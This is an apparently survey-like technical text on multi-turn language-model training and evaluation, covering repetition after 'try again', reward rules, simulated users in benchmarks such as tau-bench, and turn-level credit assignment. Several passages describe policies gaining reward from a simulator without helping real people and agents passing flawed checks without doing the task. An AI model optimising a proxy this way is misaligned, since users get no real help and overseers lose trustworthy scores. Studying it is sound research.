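If the user has supplied all the information and the model can do the task when given that information as a list, the remaining possible cause of failure is the model's own earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced those replies with a short placeholder and kept the user's messages. Accuracy on the split GSM8K problems partly recovered. In some of the recovered cases, when the replies were kept, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and relied on it in a wrong final answer.

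Huang and colleagues also looked for such effects in real conversations with chatbots. A judge found errors or habits carried over from earlier replies in 104 of 729 turns by GPT-5.2, or 14.3%. In one example, a user asks for code for one method of plotting data, then for another method, and the model keeps a setting that belongs only to the first. For the 96 turns with the three most common kinds of carryover, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length. The judge then found no carryover in any of them, so the length of the context was not the cause. Some of the 96 cases might have disappeared even with the original replies in place, since a second sample can turn out better than the first.

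Li and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment on their five models. They took 2,973 finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write only the last reply again. The average score rose by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average gap between single-prompt and conversation scores. Padding each replacement to the length of the original reply made almost no difference.

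The average effect is small because large gains and losses offset each other. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for calling software functions but fell by 13 for writing code. Code conversations often build on an earlier draft, so deleting it can hurt performance.

Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one of these replacements improved the result. That share looks high partly because each conversation had about six replies to try. In a repeat of selected cases, only 72% gave the same kind of result in all three runs.

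A model's own words are therefore one cause of the gap, but they do not fully explain it. Deleting them all is a crude remedy because some of them help. The evidence fits Laban and Hayashi's account of early guesses better than the claim of an unavoidable information limit. *Found in Conversation* suggests that much of the problem comes from behavior that post-training can change.

### Retrying after a wrong answer

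Reinforcement learning on single answers could itself create habits. In the split problems, a later turn brings new facts, but in another common kind of conversation, the user has already stated the whole problem and reports only that the answer is wrong. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined how single-turn training affects models in such conversations in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*.

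In one experiment, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on maths problems, giving one answer to each. In the test, it had up to five turns per problem, and a generic message asked it to try again after each wrong answer. It gave the same wrong answer all five times on about 70% of the problems it failed to solve.

The figure covers only failed problems, where repetition is likely to be more common than across all problems, because a model that keeps repeating a wrong answer never solves the problem. The researchers also compared published models before and after single-turn reinforcement learning, which gives better evidence that training contributes to repetition. The share of new answers fell in every pair, by amounts that varied with the model and the algorithm. It fell from 78.0% to 65.7% in a model with 32 billion parameters and from 38.0% to 15.4% in one with 1.5 billion. The smaller model's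 38.0% also shows that a small model may repeat itself a lot before any such training.

### Why a confident model repeats itself

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, so it tends to concentrate a model's probability on fewer answers. Liu and colleagues connect this to repetition through the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same question are identical. If the model gives answer $y$ with probability $q(y)$, then

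$$\text{Coll}(q) = \sum_y q(y)^2.$$

Suppose two models each choose among three possible answers. The first gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so its collision probability is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. The second gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so its collision probability is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34, and it repeats itself about half as often. The collision probability also has a proven lower bound, $\text{Coll}(q) \geq e^{-H(q)}$, where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. The bound is about 0.53 for the first model and 0.34 for the second. As the entropy falls towards zero, the probability of repetition approaches 1.

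The probability of five identical answers in a row uses fifth powers instead of squares, which gives 0.33 for the first model and 0.015 for the second. A model that ignored the feedback would need to put about 93% of its probability on one answer to repeat it five times in a row in 70% of cases.

The calculation assumes the model answers every turn as though it were the first. A model that uses the earlier turns could lower the probability of an answer that has just failed, even if it was confident in that answer at the start. Low entropy also does no harm when the favoured answer is right. The calculation therefore shows what happens if a model ignores feedback, but not why it does so. One possible reason is that single-turn training never includes a second turn, so the model is never rewarded for changing its answer.

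Their remedy, which they call unary feedback, adds those turns without anyone having to write new conversations. Training uses the same problems and automatic check, but after a wrong answer the model receives its previous attempts and a request to try again.

### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Try Again*, training with several turns raised multi-turn success by up to 14%. A few months later, Liu and colleagues at Tencent trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found no clear benefit over several turns and worse accuracy on single answers. The two designs differ in nearly everything except the model:

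| | *Try Again* | Tencent study |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems | Competition-style maths from MetaMathQA | School maths from GSM8K |
| Algorithm | PPO, with a separate model that estimates expected reward | GRPO |
| Reward for a correct answer | Halves with each turn, minus a penalty for repeated answers | Constant under two rules, declining slowly under a third |
| Test of the single-turn model | Five independent answers in one comparison, five turns in another | Eight independent answers, and eight turns |
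| Test of the multi-turn model | Five turns | Eight independent answers, and eight turns |
| Effect on accuracy over several turns | Up to 14% higher, or just over 6% when both models get five turns | No clear benefit |
| Effect on single answers | Preserved or improved | Worse under the constant rewards, little changed under the declining one |

The Tencent group mainly criticizes the comparison of independent with sequential attempts. The 14% figure comes from comparing a multi-turn model, which is told after each failed attempt that it was wrong, with a single-turn model that writes five answers without feedback. The feedback gives the multi-turn model an advantage that does not come from better reasoning.

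The size of the advantage is easy to calculate. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.8, another wrong answer with 0.1 and the correct one with 0.1. Two independent attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A model with the same preferences that never repeats a rejected answer succeeds with probability

$$0.1 + 0.8 \times \frac{0.1}{0.2} + 0.1 \times \frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx 0.51.$$

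The model's knowledge of maths has not increased. *Try Again* also makes a fairer comparison by giving models trained with one, five or ten turns the same five turns in the test. The multi-turn models still did better, by a little more than 6% in relative terms at their best.

The same arithmetic affects the tests on other subjects. MMLU questions have four options, so five blind guesses would include the right one 76% of the time, and a model that never repeated an option would find it by the fourth turn. In the five-turn results, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on MMLU before training, 66.8% after single-turn training and 85.2% after multi-turn training. These scores reflect how readily the model changes its answer at least as much as they reflect its general knowledge.

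The Tencent study has the better design because it tests both kinds of model in both ways, but the researchers set the sampling temperature to 0 in validation. At that setting a model nearly always picks its most probable token, so its eight "independent" answers should be almost identical and amount to little more than one attempt.

The single-turn model scored about as well with eight independent answers as with eight turns. If the eight independent answers were effectively one, then seven more turns with feedback gained the model almost nothing, as would happen if it repeated itself. The multi-turn model did worse on independent answers but matched the single-turn model over eight turns, so it must have made up for a worse first answer on later turns. On this reading, the Tencent data agree with *Try Again* that multi-turn training teaches a model to revise, but also show that learning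 to revise can make the first answer worse.

The choice of problems also matters. The Tencent group trained and tested on GSM8K, where there is little left to gain. In *Try Again*, the same model scored 93.0% on GSM8K after single-turn training on the harder problems and 95.3% after multi-turn training. This gain of about 2 points is close to the Tencent group's result of no clear gain. On the harder problems themselves, the model scored 79.7% after single-turn training and 88.5% after multi-turn training.

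### How the reward rule affects the first answer

The three update rules in the Tencent study offer an explanation for the loss on single answers. Under the first rule, a correct final answer earns a reward of 1, and the update reinforces every answer in the conversation, including the wrong ones before it. The second rule gives the same reward but updates only the last answer. The third reinforces every answer, with a reward that depends on the turn $t$ in which the model succeeds:

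$$r = \frac{1}{\log_2(t+1)}.$$

Success in the first turn earns 1, in the second 0.63, in the third 0.5 and in the eighth 0.32. With only one turn, all three rules are the same.

Under the first two reward rules, a model that fails and then succeeds earns as much as one that succeeds immediately, so the reward does little to train the model to answer correctly the first time. Single-answer accuracy fell under both rules. With the declining reward, it fell less, and the difference between single-turn and multi-turn training largely disappeared. The researchers were surprised that the first rule did better than the second, even though it rewards wrong answers along with the right one.

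The rule in *Try Again* is much steeper. A correct answer in turn $t$ earns $0.5^t$, so success in the third turn is worth a quarter of success in the first, compared with half in the Tencent rule. The full version subtracts

$$\lambda\left(1 - \frac{E}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is the number of turns, $E$ the number of different answers and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. A model that gives the same wrong answer twice and then the right one has two different answers in three turns, and loses $\lambda/3$. Both terms reward a good first answer, which may be why single-turn accuracy held up. Whether it also improved is unclear: the main results include a gain with a single turn, but the appendix describes all the models as similar there.

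The decline in reward seems to affect speed more than eventual success. Success over several turns was about the same with the halving reward, a linear decline and a constant reward, but the halving reward reduced the number of attempts by roughly 10%.

### An experiment that could settle it

The Tencent group has a theoretical reason to expect little from multi-turn training. They distinguish tasks with complete information, where a previous attempt contributes only the fact that its answer was wrong, from tasks with incomplete information, where the model needs information from earlier turns. They place maths problems in the first category and argue that most multi-turn reasoning belongs there. But a GSM8K problem such as the snowball problem moves from the first category to the second if the user reveals it one shard at a time, instead of stating it in full and then repeating that the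 answer is wrong. The Tencent result applies to problems stated in full, and does not show whether multi-turn training helps with sharded problems or with agents that work through many tool calls.

A decisive experiment on retrying would vary one thing at a time. It would train copies of the same model with GRPO on both sets of problems, using one turn for some copies and five for others. Half of the five-turn runs would use a constant reward and the other half a halving reward. Every copy would generate the same total number of answers, since five-turn training otherwise gives a model more attempts per problem. Each combination would need several random seeds. The experiment would then test every model on both independent answers and successive turns, at a temperature that allows the independent answers to differ.

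A further baseline would help show whether the multi-turn model learns from its failed attempts or only avoids repeating them. A simple program could sample answers from the single-turn model and discard repeats, without showing the model its earlier attempts. If the multi-turn model did no better over five turns than this program, its training would have taught it only not to repeat itself. If it did better on the harder problems and its first answers were no worse, the case for multi-turn training would be strong even when the user adds nothing but "try again". If the advantage disappeared when the single-turn model also received five turns, the Tencent group would be right about this kind of task.

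## What replies to the model: tools, environments and simulated users

The simplest reply a model can get in a live test is a request to try again. In other tests, the model receives the output of a program, messages from a simulated user, or messages from a real person. Each type of reply lets evaluators measure more of the model's behavior than the one before, but is harder to check.

### Fixed phrases and programs

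Replying with a fixed phrase shows whether a model abandons a wrong answer. Anyone can check the wording, so the only possible error is sending it at the wrong time. For example, if the answer key is wrong, a correct answer gets the reply to try again. A model that asks for a missing fact gets the same reply as one that guesses, so the test can't show whether asking would have helped.

When a program replies to the model, it runs the model's command or looks up a record, so the result depends on what the model requested. Testers can see whether the model chooses the right tool, reads the result correctly and recovers from error messages. They can also inspect the program's code, and the same command in the same starting state normally gives the same result.

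Programs still introduce errors. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. The audit found that 28 tasks, about a third, needed repair, some for more than one defect. In 57% of these 28 tasks, the instructions did not match what the final check required. In 43%, something outside the test, such as a software package or a web page, had changed since the test was released. In 29%, memory or disk limits were so tight that a correct solution could fail.

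Some apparent tools are partly language models. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) builds a test around 11,004 functions of online services. The environment returns a stored response if it has one, and otherwise a language model makes one up. Success then means agreeing with that response, which may differ from what the real service would return.

Their test also has a simulated user, who starts with a vague question, such as when "a big game" will take place, and mentions the league, team, city and month only when the agent asks. A second model call checks each user message for faults such as repetition or ignoring the conversation, and a third rewrites the faulty ones. In a sample of 1,272 messages, the checker flagged 43%. After rewriting, automatic rules detected 197 defects, down from 335, and people preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs. However, even a message without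 defects may not be one that a real user would send.

### A simulated customer and a real database

τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark from 2024, combines a simulated user with a database that a program can check. It has 115 tasks at an online shop and 50 at an airline. A language model plays the customer, following a written instruction. In one shop task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no suitable keyboard is available, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat. The agent, which is the model under test, doesn't see this instruction. It has tools for reading and changing the database, and a written policy that limits what it may do.

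At the end, a program compares the database with a single correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed. The reward is 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's reliability measure, pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ independent attempts at a task. An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of $0.8^4 \approx 0.41$.

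*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the simulated customer in τ-bench ends the conversation only when the instruction's goal is satisfied. A real customer might lose patience and leave, but τ-bench can't measure whether an agent drives customers away.

The database comparison is exact, but the state it compares against can be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on a university leaderboard for agents, lists known issues in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Some of the excluded answer keys contain the wrong passenger details, and others require cancellations that the policy forbids. *SABER* (2025) also found underspecified shop tasks, such as an instruction to pay with "the credit card" when the customer has several on file.

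τ²-bench, the successor, has similar problems. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, had experts review an agent's work on 112 shop tasks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 11: the benchmark had failed eight successful attempts and passed three unsuccessful ones. One of the published examples is about flights, although the count is for the shop. A customer cancels two reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the program searches for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another example, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning anything. The agent passes because the expected database is also unchanged.

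The maintainers of τ-bench released corrected task sets as τ³-bench in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. Most research on how simulated customers differ from people used the original.

### Replacing the simulator with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, producing 495 conversations with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same agent and tasks with each of 31 language models as the customer: 18 proprietary, nine open and four that their developers had trained to imitate users or people.

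To compare the simulators with people, they defined the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}.$$

The first four scores concern behavior. $D_1$ is communication style, such as message length and politeness. $D_2$ is how much information the customer gives and how early. $D_3$ covers questions, doubt and pushback, and $D_4$ covers signs of frustration, accusations and changes of approach. Each score averages several habits. If a habit has rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, its similarity is

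$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 100 × (2 × 15.3) / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the conversation match people's.

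DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 simulators. The human column below shows how well the groups of people matched each other:

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Outcome calibration | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Survey agreement | 97.4 | 74.3 |
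| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

About two-thirds of the difference comes from communication style and survey answers. Outcome calibration matters more for a benchmark that scores only the database, and on that measure the simulator with the highest index is within four points of people. GPT-4o was slightly better calibrated, at 90.4, although its index was only 71.2. The index alone is therefore not enough to choose a simulator that gives accurate success rates. General ability did not reliably predict the index outside the GPT series, so the most capable model is not necessarily the best simulator either.

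Simulated users behave differently from people in ways that make the agent's work easier. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. In one product return, a person typed only a name and postcode, did not know which order was meant, and needed eight turns. GPT-4o wrote complete sentences, confirmed the order number, named the refund method and finished in three turns.

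GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. The four specialized simulators produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complex instructions.

They also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

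The people also said whether the agent had completed the task and rated qualities such as efficiency and smoothness. Their answers were only weakly related to τ-bench's reward. They considered 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. The quality ratings were almost the same for both rewards.

Neither measure is fully reliable. The customer can't compare the database with the correct final state, so they may not notice a mistake. An agent that rightly refuses a refund earns a reward of 1 for leaving the database unchanged, even though the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Faulty answer keys also cause the two measures to disagree. The reward is a poor measure of customer satisfaction, but it can still help check whether the agent changed the right records.

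### Difficulty and dialect

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of 9 points between two published agents may therefore be due entirely to the simulators, if their developers used different ones.

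To compare the simulator with people, the researchers first ran each task five times with GPT-4o in both roles. They then chose 18 tasks, three at each success level from zero to five out of five, so average success with the simulator was 50%. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks. Average success with participants in the United States was 45.2%.

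The simulator underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, but with only 39.0% on tasks that had a 60% success rate in simulation.

Part of this pattern comes from using the same five runs to choose the tasks and to represent the simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), so the lowest group would probably improve if the runs were repeated with the same simulator. Selection alone would not explain the 60% group's result, because 39.0% is below the overall average, but that result depends on only three tasks.

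In the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of the White speakers' tasks and 39.4% of the Black speakers' tasks, with calibration errors of 11.7 and 20.3 points respectively. The gap in success remained after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among participants aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 people. The comparison can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups, but it does show that a simulated success rate of 50% would be about right on average for the White speakers and more than 10 points too high for the Black speakers.

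### Which way the error goes

Both studies found that simulated customers are too polite and tend to make agents look better on average. The studies disagree about difficult tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe simulators as an "easy mode", while Seshadri and colleagues found that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks.

The two findings can both be true. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an overall average, and the calibration error doesn't show their direction because it uses absolute differences. The studies also used different agents and mixes of tasks. Zhou and colleagues label a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all simulators, which depends less on chance than five runs with one simulator. Reporting whether their simulators produced success rates that were too high or too low at each difficulty level would help resolve the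 disagreement.

Participants in both studies were acting out someone else's request, which can cause errors that real customers would be less likely to make. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the user alone for 62.2% of 45 failed conversations with people, compared with 40.0% of 45 with the simulator. A participant told to ask for two items is more likely to forget one than a customer who needs both. The measured success rates with people may therefore be too low, which would make the simulator appear to inflate success more than it does.

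Benchmarks are most often used to rank agents, but neither study tests this use, because each had people talk to only one agent. A simulator that added 10 points to every agent's score would not change the ranking.

### When the policy adapts to the simulator

The effect of a simulator's error can grow during training. Let $J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ with the simulator and $J_{\text{people}}(\pi)$ its expected reward with people. A test measures $J_{\text{sim}}$ for a finished policy, whereas training changes the policy to increase $J_{\text{sim}}$ and can do so by widening the gap between $J_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{people}}$. For example, a policy that learns to rely on complete, polite requests gets more reward in simulation without becoming more useful to people.

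Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, isolated this effect. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to chatbots. Two judges scored each whole conversation, and the researchers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

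They then asked 283 people to do writing tasks over at least five turns. At each turn, a participant saw replies from two assistants, chose one and continued from it.

| Assistant | Score with role-playing simulator | Score with fine-tuned simulator | Share of choices won against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing simulator | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
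| Trained with fine-tuned simulator | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator by 20 points, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original no more often than chance. With the same judges, its score with the more realistic, fine-tuned simulator also rose by 12 points, even though people did not notice an improvement. Using larger models for role-playing brought no significant gain, whereas larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants.

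This result makes the User-Sim Index harder to interpret. Suh and colleagues based their fine-tuned simulator on the approach behind UserLM, but UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index, below many ordinary prompted models. The index is based on customer service conversations with precise instructions, while the training study used open conversations, and a simulator can be useful in one setting but poor in the other.

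### A simulator that also gives the reward

In *EIBench*, the simulated user supplies both the reply and the reward. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 2,222 scenarios in which a model has to comfort someone, hold a boundary under pressure, repair trust after its own mistake or build rapport, and reserved 213 of them for testing.

After each reply, the simulator writes the user's next message and updates two numbers from 0 to 100. One, $a$, is the strength of the user's negative emotion, and the other, $t$, is the quality of the relationship. The turn-level reward is

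$$r_\tau = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{-\Delta a_\tau}{100} + \frac{\Delta t_\tau}{100}\right),$$

where $\Delta$ is the change during turn $\tau$. If a reply lowers negative emotion from 80 to 70 and raises the relationship score from 20 to 26, it earns (0.10 + 0.06) / 2 = 0.08.

A separate outcome reward compares the final state with three reference points for the scenario. The starting state scores 0, a realistic good outcome +1 and a breakdown −1. Suppose negative emotion starts at 80, a good outcome is 30 and the conversation ends at 55. That is halfway to the good outcome, so the emotion score is 0.5. The relationship is scored separately, and the outcome reward is the average of the two scores.

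Training combines both rewards. With Qwen3-Max as the simulator, it raised the test score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale from −100 to +100. Without the turn-level reward, the trained model reached only −4.9. The model trained with both rewards kept most of its gain when the simulator was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not used in training. Its score there rose from −23.7 to +16.6.

The larger trained model, Qwen3-32B, shows more adaptation to the training simulator. With Qwen3-Max as the simulated user, it scored +28.7, higher than any of the 15 untrained models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it scored +18.9, and seven of the untrained models scored higher. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also each ranked higher when they simulated the user themselves. Qwen3-Max ranked third with itself as the user and eleventh with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked second with itself and tenth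 with Qwen3-Max.

In more than 4,000 comparisons, people talked to two of the 15 untrained models and chose the better one. With each simulator's own model excluded, the human ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with Qwen3-Max's ranking and 0.70 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. EIBench can therefore rank untrained models roughly as people do. It is less clear whether the change in $a$ after a particular reply is accurate, because a language model produces the number and there is no database to check it against.

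How demanding the simulated user is also affects what the model learns. *RLVER* (2025) also used a simulated user's emotions as a reward. A receptive version of the user could respond well to general encouragement, so a policy trained with it can earn reward for comforting words that do not help. A more demanding version gave positive feedback only if the model addressed the user's actual goal.

### The case for simulators and the human check they need

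Reinforcement learning on conversations would be nearly impossible at its current scale without simulators. The Los Alamos study generated 2,048 answers for each update. If each answer were a conversation with five user messages, people would have to write 10,240 messages before every update. A simulator can also give every agent the same instructions, but the conversations still differ because of random sampling.

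Safety is another reason to simulate users, because testing a crisis-support model on people in distress could harm them. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, trained a simulator for mental-health support to expose such failures before deployment, and found a strong correlation between failure rates in simulation and in real conversations. For safety testing, this correlation is a more useful check than whether the simulated user's messages sound human.

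How to check simulator results with people depends on the claim. To compare agents, Zhou and colleagues recommend testing broadly with simulators, then with people on a smaller set of easier and harder tasks from each domain. The developers should then report whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulators, which requires people to test several agents. A claim about success rates also needs participants from the groups that will use the system. To make role-playing more natural, *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) gives participants facts and instructions as the conversation develops instead of a fixed script at the start.

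A simulator that supplies rewards needs to be compared with real users' ratings. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) makes this comparison on 909 conversations. The simulator rates every turn, and the researchers correlate the average with the person's single rating of the whole conversation. The trained simulators agreed with people better than prompted ones did. But this comparison does not validate the rewards for individual turns, because two simulators can give the same average and disagree about which turn was helpful.

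After training, people also need to compare the new policy with the original, as they did in the study by Suh and colleagues. Checking the simulator before training isn't enough, because the changed policy can lead it into conversations that the check didn't cover. Testing the policy with a simulator not used in training is a cheaper first step. EIBench includes such a test, but its comparison with people covered only the untrained models.

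## How a reward is divided among the turns that earned it

The simulated user in EIBench produces a score after every reply, but most live tasks produce only one score, at the end, based on whether the final database or answer is correct. Training needs an advantage for every token the model wrote, so some rule has to convert that one score into credit for each turn.

### The multi-turn setting

Let $x$ be the task. Before turn $t$, the history is

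$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where each $a$ is an output of the model and each $o$ is the reply to it. The policy $\pi$ samples the next output from its probabilities given this history, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. An output can contain reasoning along with a tool call, a message or the final answer, and the attempt ends with output $a_T$. *Self-Credit* (2026) describes search agents in this way, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

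The return from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$R_{t:T} = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t} r_k.$$

With only an outcome reward and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 1, every turn has the same return, so the return can't be used to tell which turn earned the reward.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, treats an agent's task as partially observed, meaning that the history $h_t$ does not contain the whole state of the world. For example, a web page the model has not opened can determine the outcome without appearing in $h_t$. Replies to the model stay in the history as context, but training adjusts only the probabilities of tokens the model wrote.

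### One advantage for every turn

The simplest rule is to sample several rollouts of the same task, compute each rollout's advantage from their outcome rewards with the GRPO formula, and assign that advantage to every turn in the rollout. *TAPO* (2026) describes this as the usual practice in group-based training of agents.

Suppose the question is what year a film's director was born, and the policy searches once and then answers. In rollout 1, the search finds the director's biography and the answer is right. In rollout 2, the search returns pages about another film, but the policy still gives the right year from memory. In rollout 3, the search finds the biography, but the policy copies the wrong date from it. In rollout 4, the search fails and the answer is wrong.

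| Rollout | Search | Answer | Reward | Advantage of both turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Bad | Right | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Good | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Bad | Wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the population standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training on this group makes the bad search in rollout 2 more likely and the good search in rollout 3 less likely.

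Some implementations copy the reward to every turn before computing the mean and standard deviation, as *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) does, so longer rollouts have more weight in both. The advantages in the example stay the same because every rollout has two turns. If the two failures had taken four turns each, the mean over all 12 turns would be 0.33, and the advantages would be +1.41 for successes and −0.71 for failures.

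### When copying is good enough

Copying the final reward to every turn misjudges some turns, as when a lucky guess follows a bad search or the model misreads a page after a good one, but these errors can average out over many rollouts. Suppose that good searches lead to right answers 80% of the time and bad searches 40%, and that half of all searches are good. Overall success is then 60%, and if right answers earn 1 and wrong answers 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.49. The average advantage is (0.8 − 0.6) / 0.49 ≈ +0.41 for good searches and −0.41 for bad ones.

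The smaller a turn's effect on the success rate, the more rollouts are needed to measure it. If half of $n$ rollouts contain a good search and half a bad one, the measured difference in success rate has a standard error of at most $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 25 rollouts, the error is at most 20 percentage points, so a true difference of 40 points is at least twice the error. For a true difference of 4 points, the same ratio takes 2,500 rollouts. The rollouts can come from different tasks if the same kind of choice comes up in all of them.

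Copying the same reward to every turn is reasonable for short tasks in which each turn has a large effect and rollouts take little compute. Zhang calls this method crude but workable for shorter trajectories, and contrasts these with a software-engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns. In that setup, one wrong tool call in the third turn can cause dozens of correct calls to be penalized.

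Copying the same advantage to every turn can teach a model a lot, even in long tasks. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps per attempt. Ordinary GRPO, which copies advantages this way, raised the model's success rate from 4.1% to 72.8%. The 72.8% is therefore the baseline for judging methods that assign credit more precisely.

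Copying fails completely when every rollout in a group earns the same reward, even if some came much closer to success than others.

### Adding a reward for each turn

One remedy is to score the search separately. A program can check whether the call worked, or a judge can rate it, with or without a rubric. If a good search earns 1 and a bad one 0, normalizing within the group gives search credits of +1, −1, +1 and −1.

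Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, combine such credits with the outcome advantage in a method they call MT-GRPO. (*When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses the same name for its copying rule.) For turn $k$ of $K$ in rollout $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{l-k} A^{I}_{i,l} + \alpha^{K-k} A^{O}_i,$$

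where $A^I$ is the normalized turn credit, $A^O$ is the normalized outcome and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later events. An early turn also gets credit for later turn rewards, so the policy has a reason to prepare for them. The last turn gets only the outcome advantage.

| Rollout | Search credit | Search turn, $\alpha = 1$ | Search turn, $\alpha = 0.5$ | Answer turn | Both turns, rewards merged first |
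|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good search, right answer | +1 | +2 | +1.5 | +1 | +1.41 |
| 2: bad search, right answer | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 3: good search, wrong answer | +1 | 0 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 4: bad search, wrong answer | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −1.41 |

With $\alpha = 1$, training no longer reinforces the bad search in rollout 2, but does not discourage it either. With $\alpha = 0.5$, all four searches get credit with the correct sign. The result therefore depends on the weight $\alpha$, which someone has to choose.

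The last column shows the result of adding the search and outcome rewards before normalization. The totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and both turns of a rollout share one advantage. The right answer in rollout 2 and the wrong answer in rollout 3 therefore both get an advantage of zero. Merging uses the same rewards as MT-GRPO but doesn't preserve which turn earned each one.

Wei and colleagues tested this difference on trivia questions, using a 7-billion-parameter model that had to search Wikipedia once and then answer. Its answers exactly matched the reference 33% of the time with merged rewards and 50% with MT-GRPO. Outcome-only training scored 0%, but in that run the model had stopped using the search tool. Comparing MT-GRPO with merged rewards is more informative because both methods used the same turn rewards.

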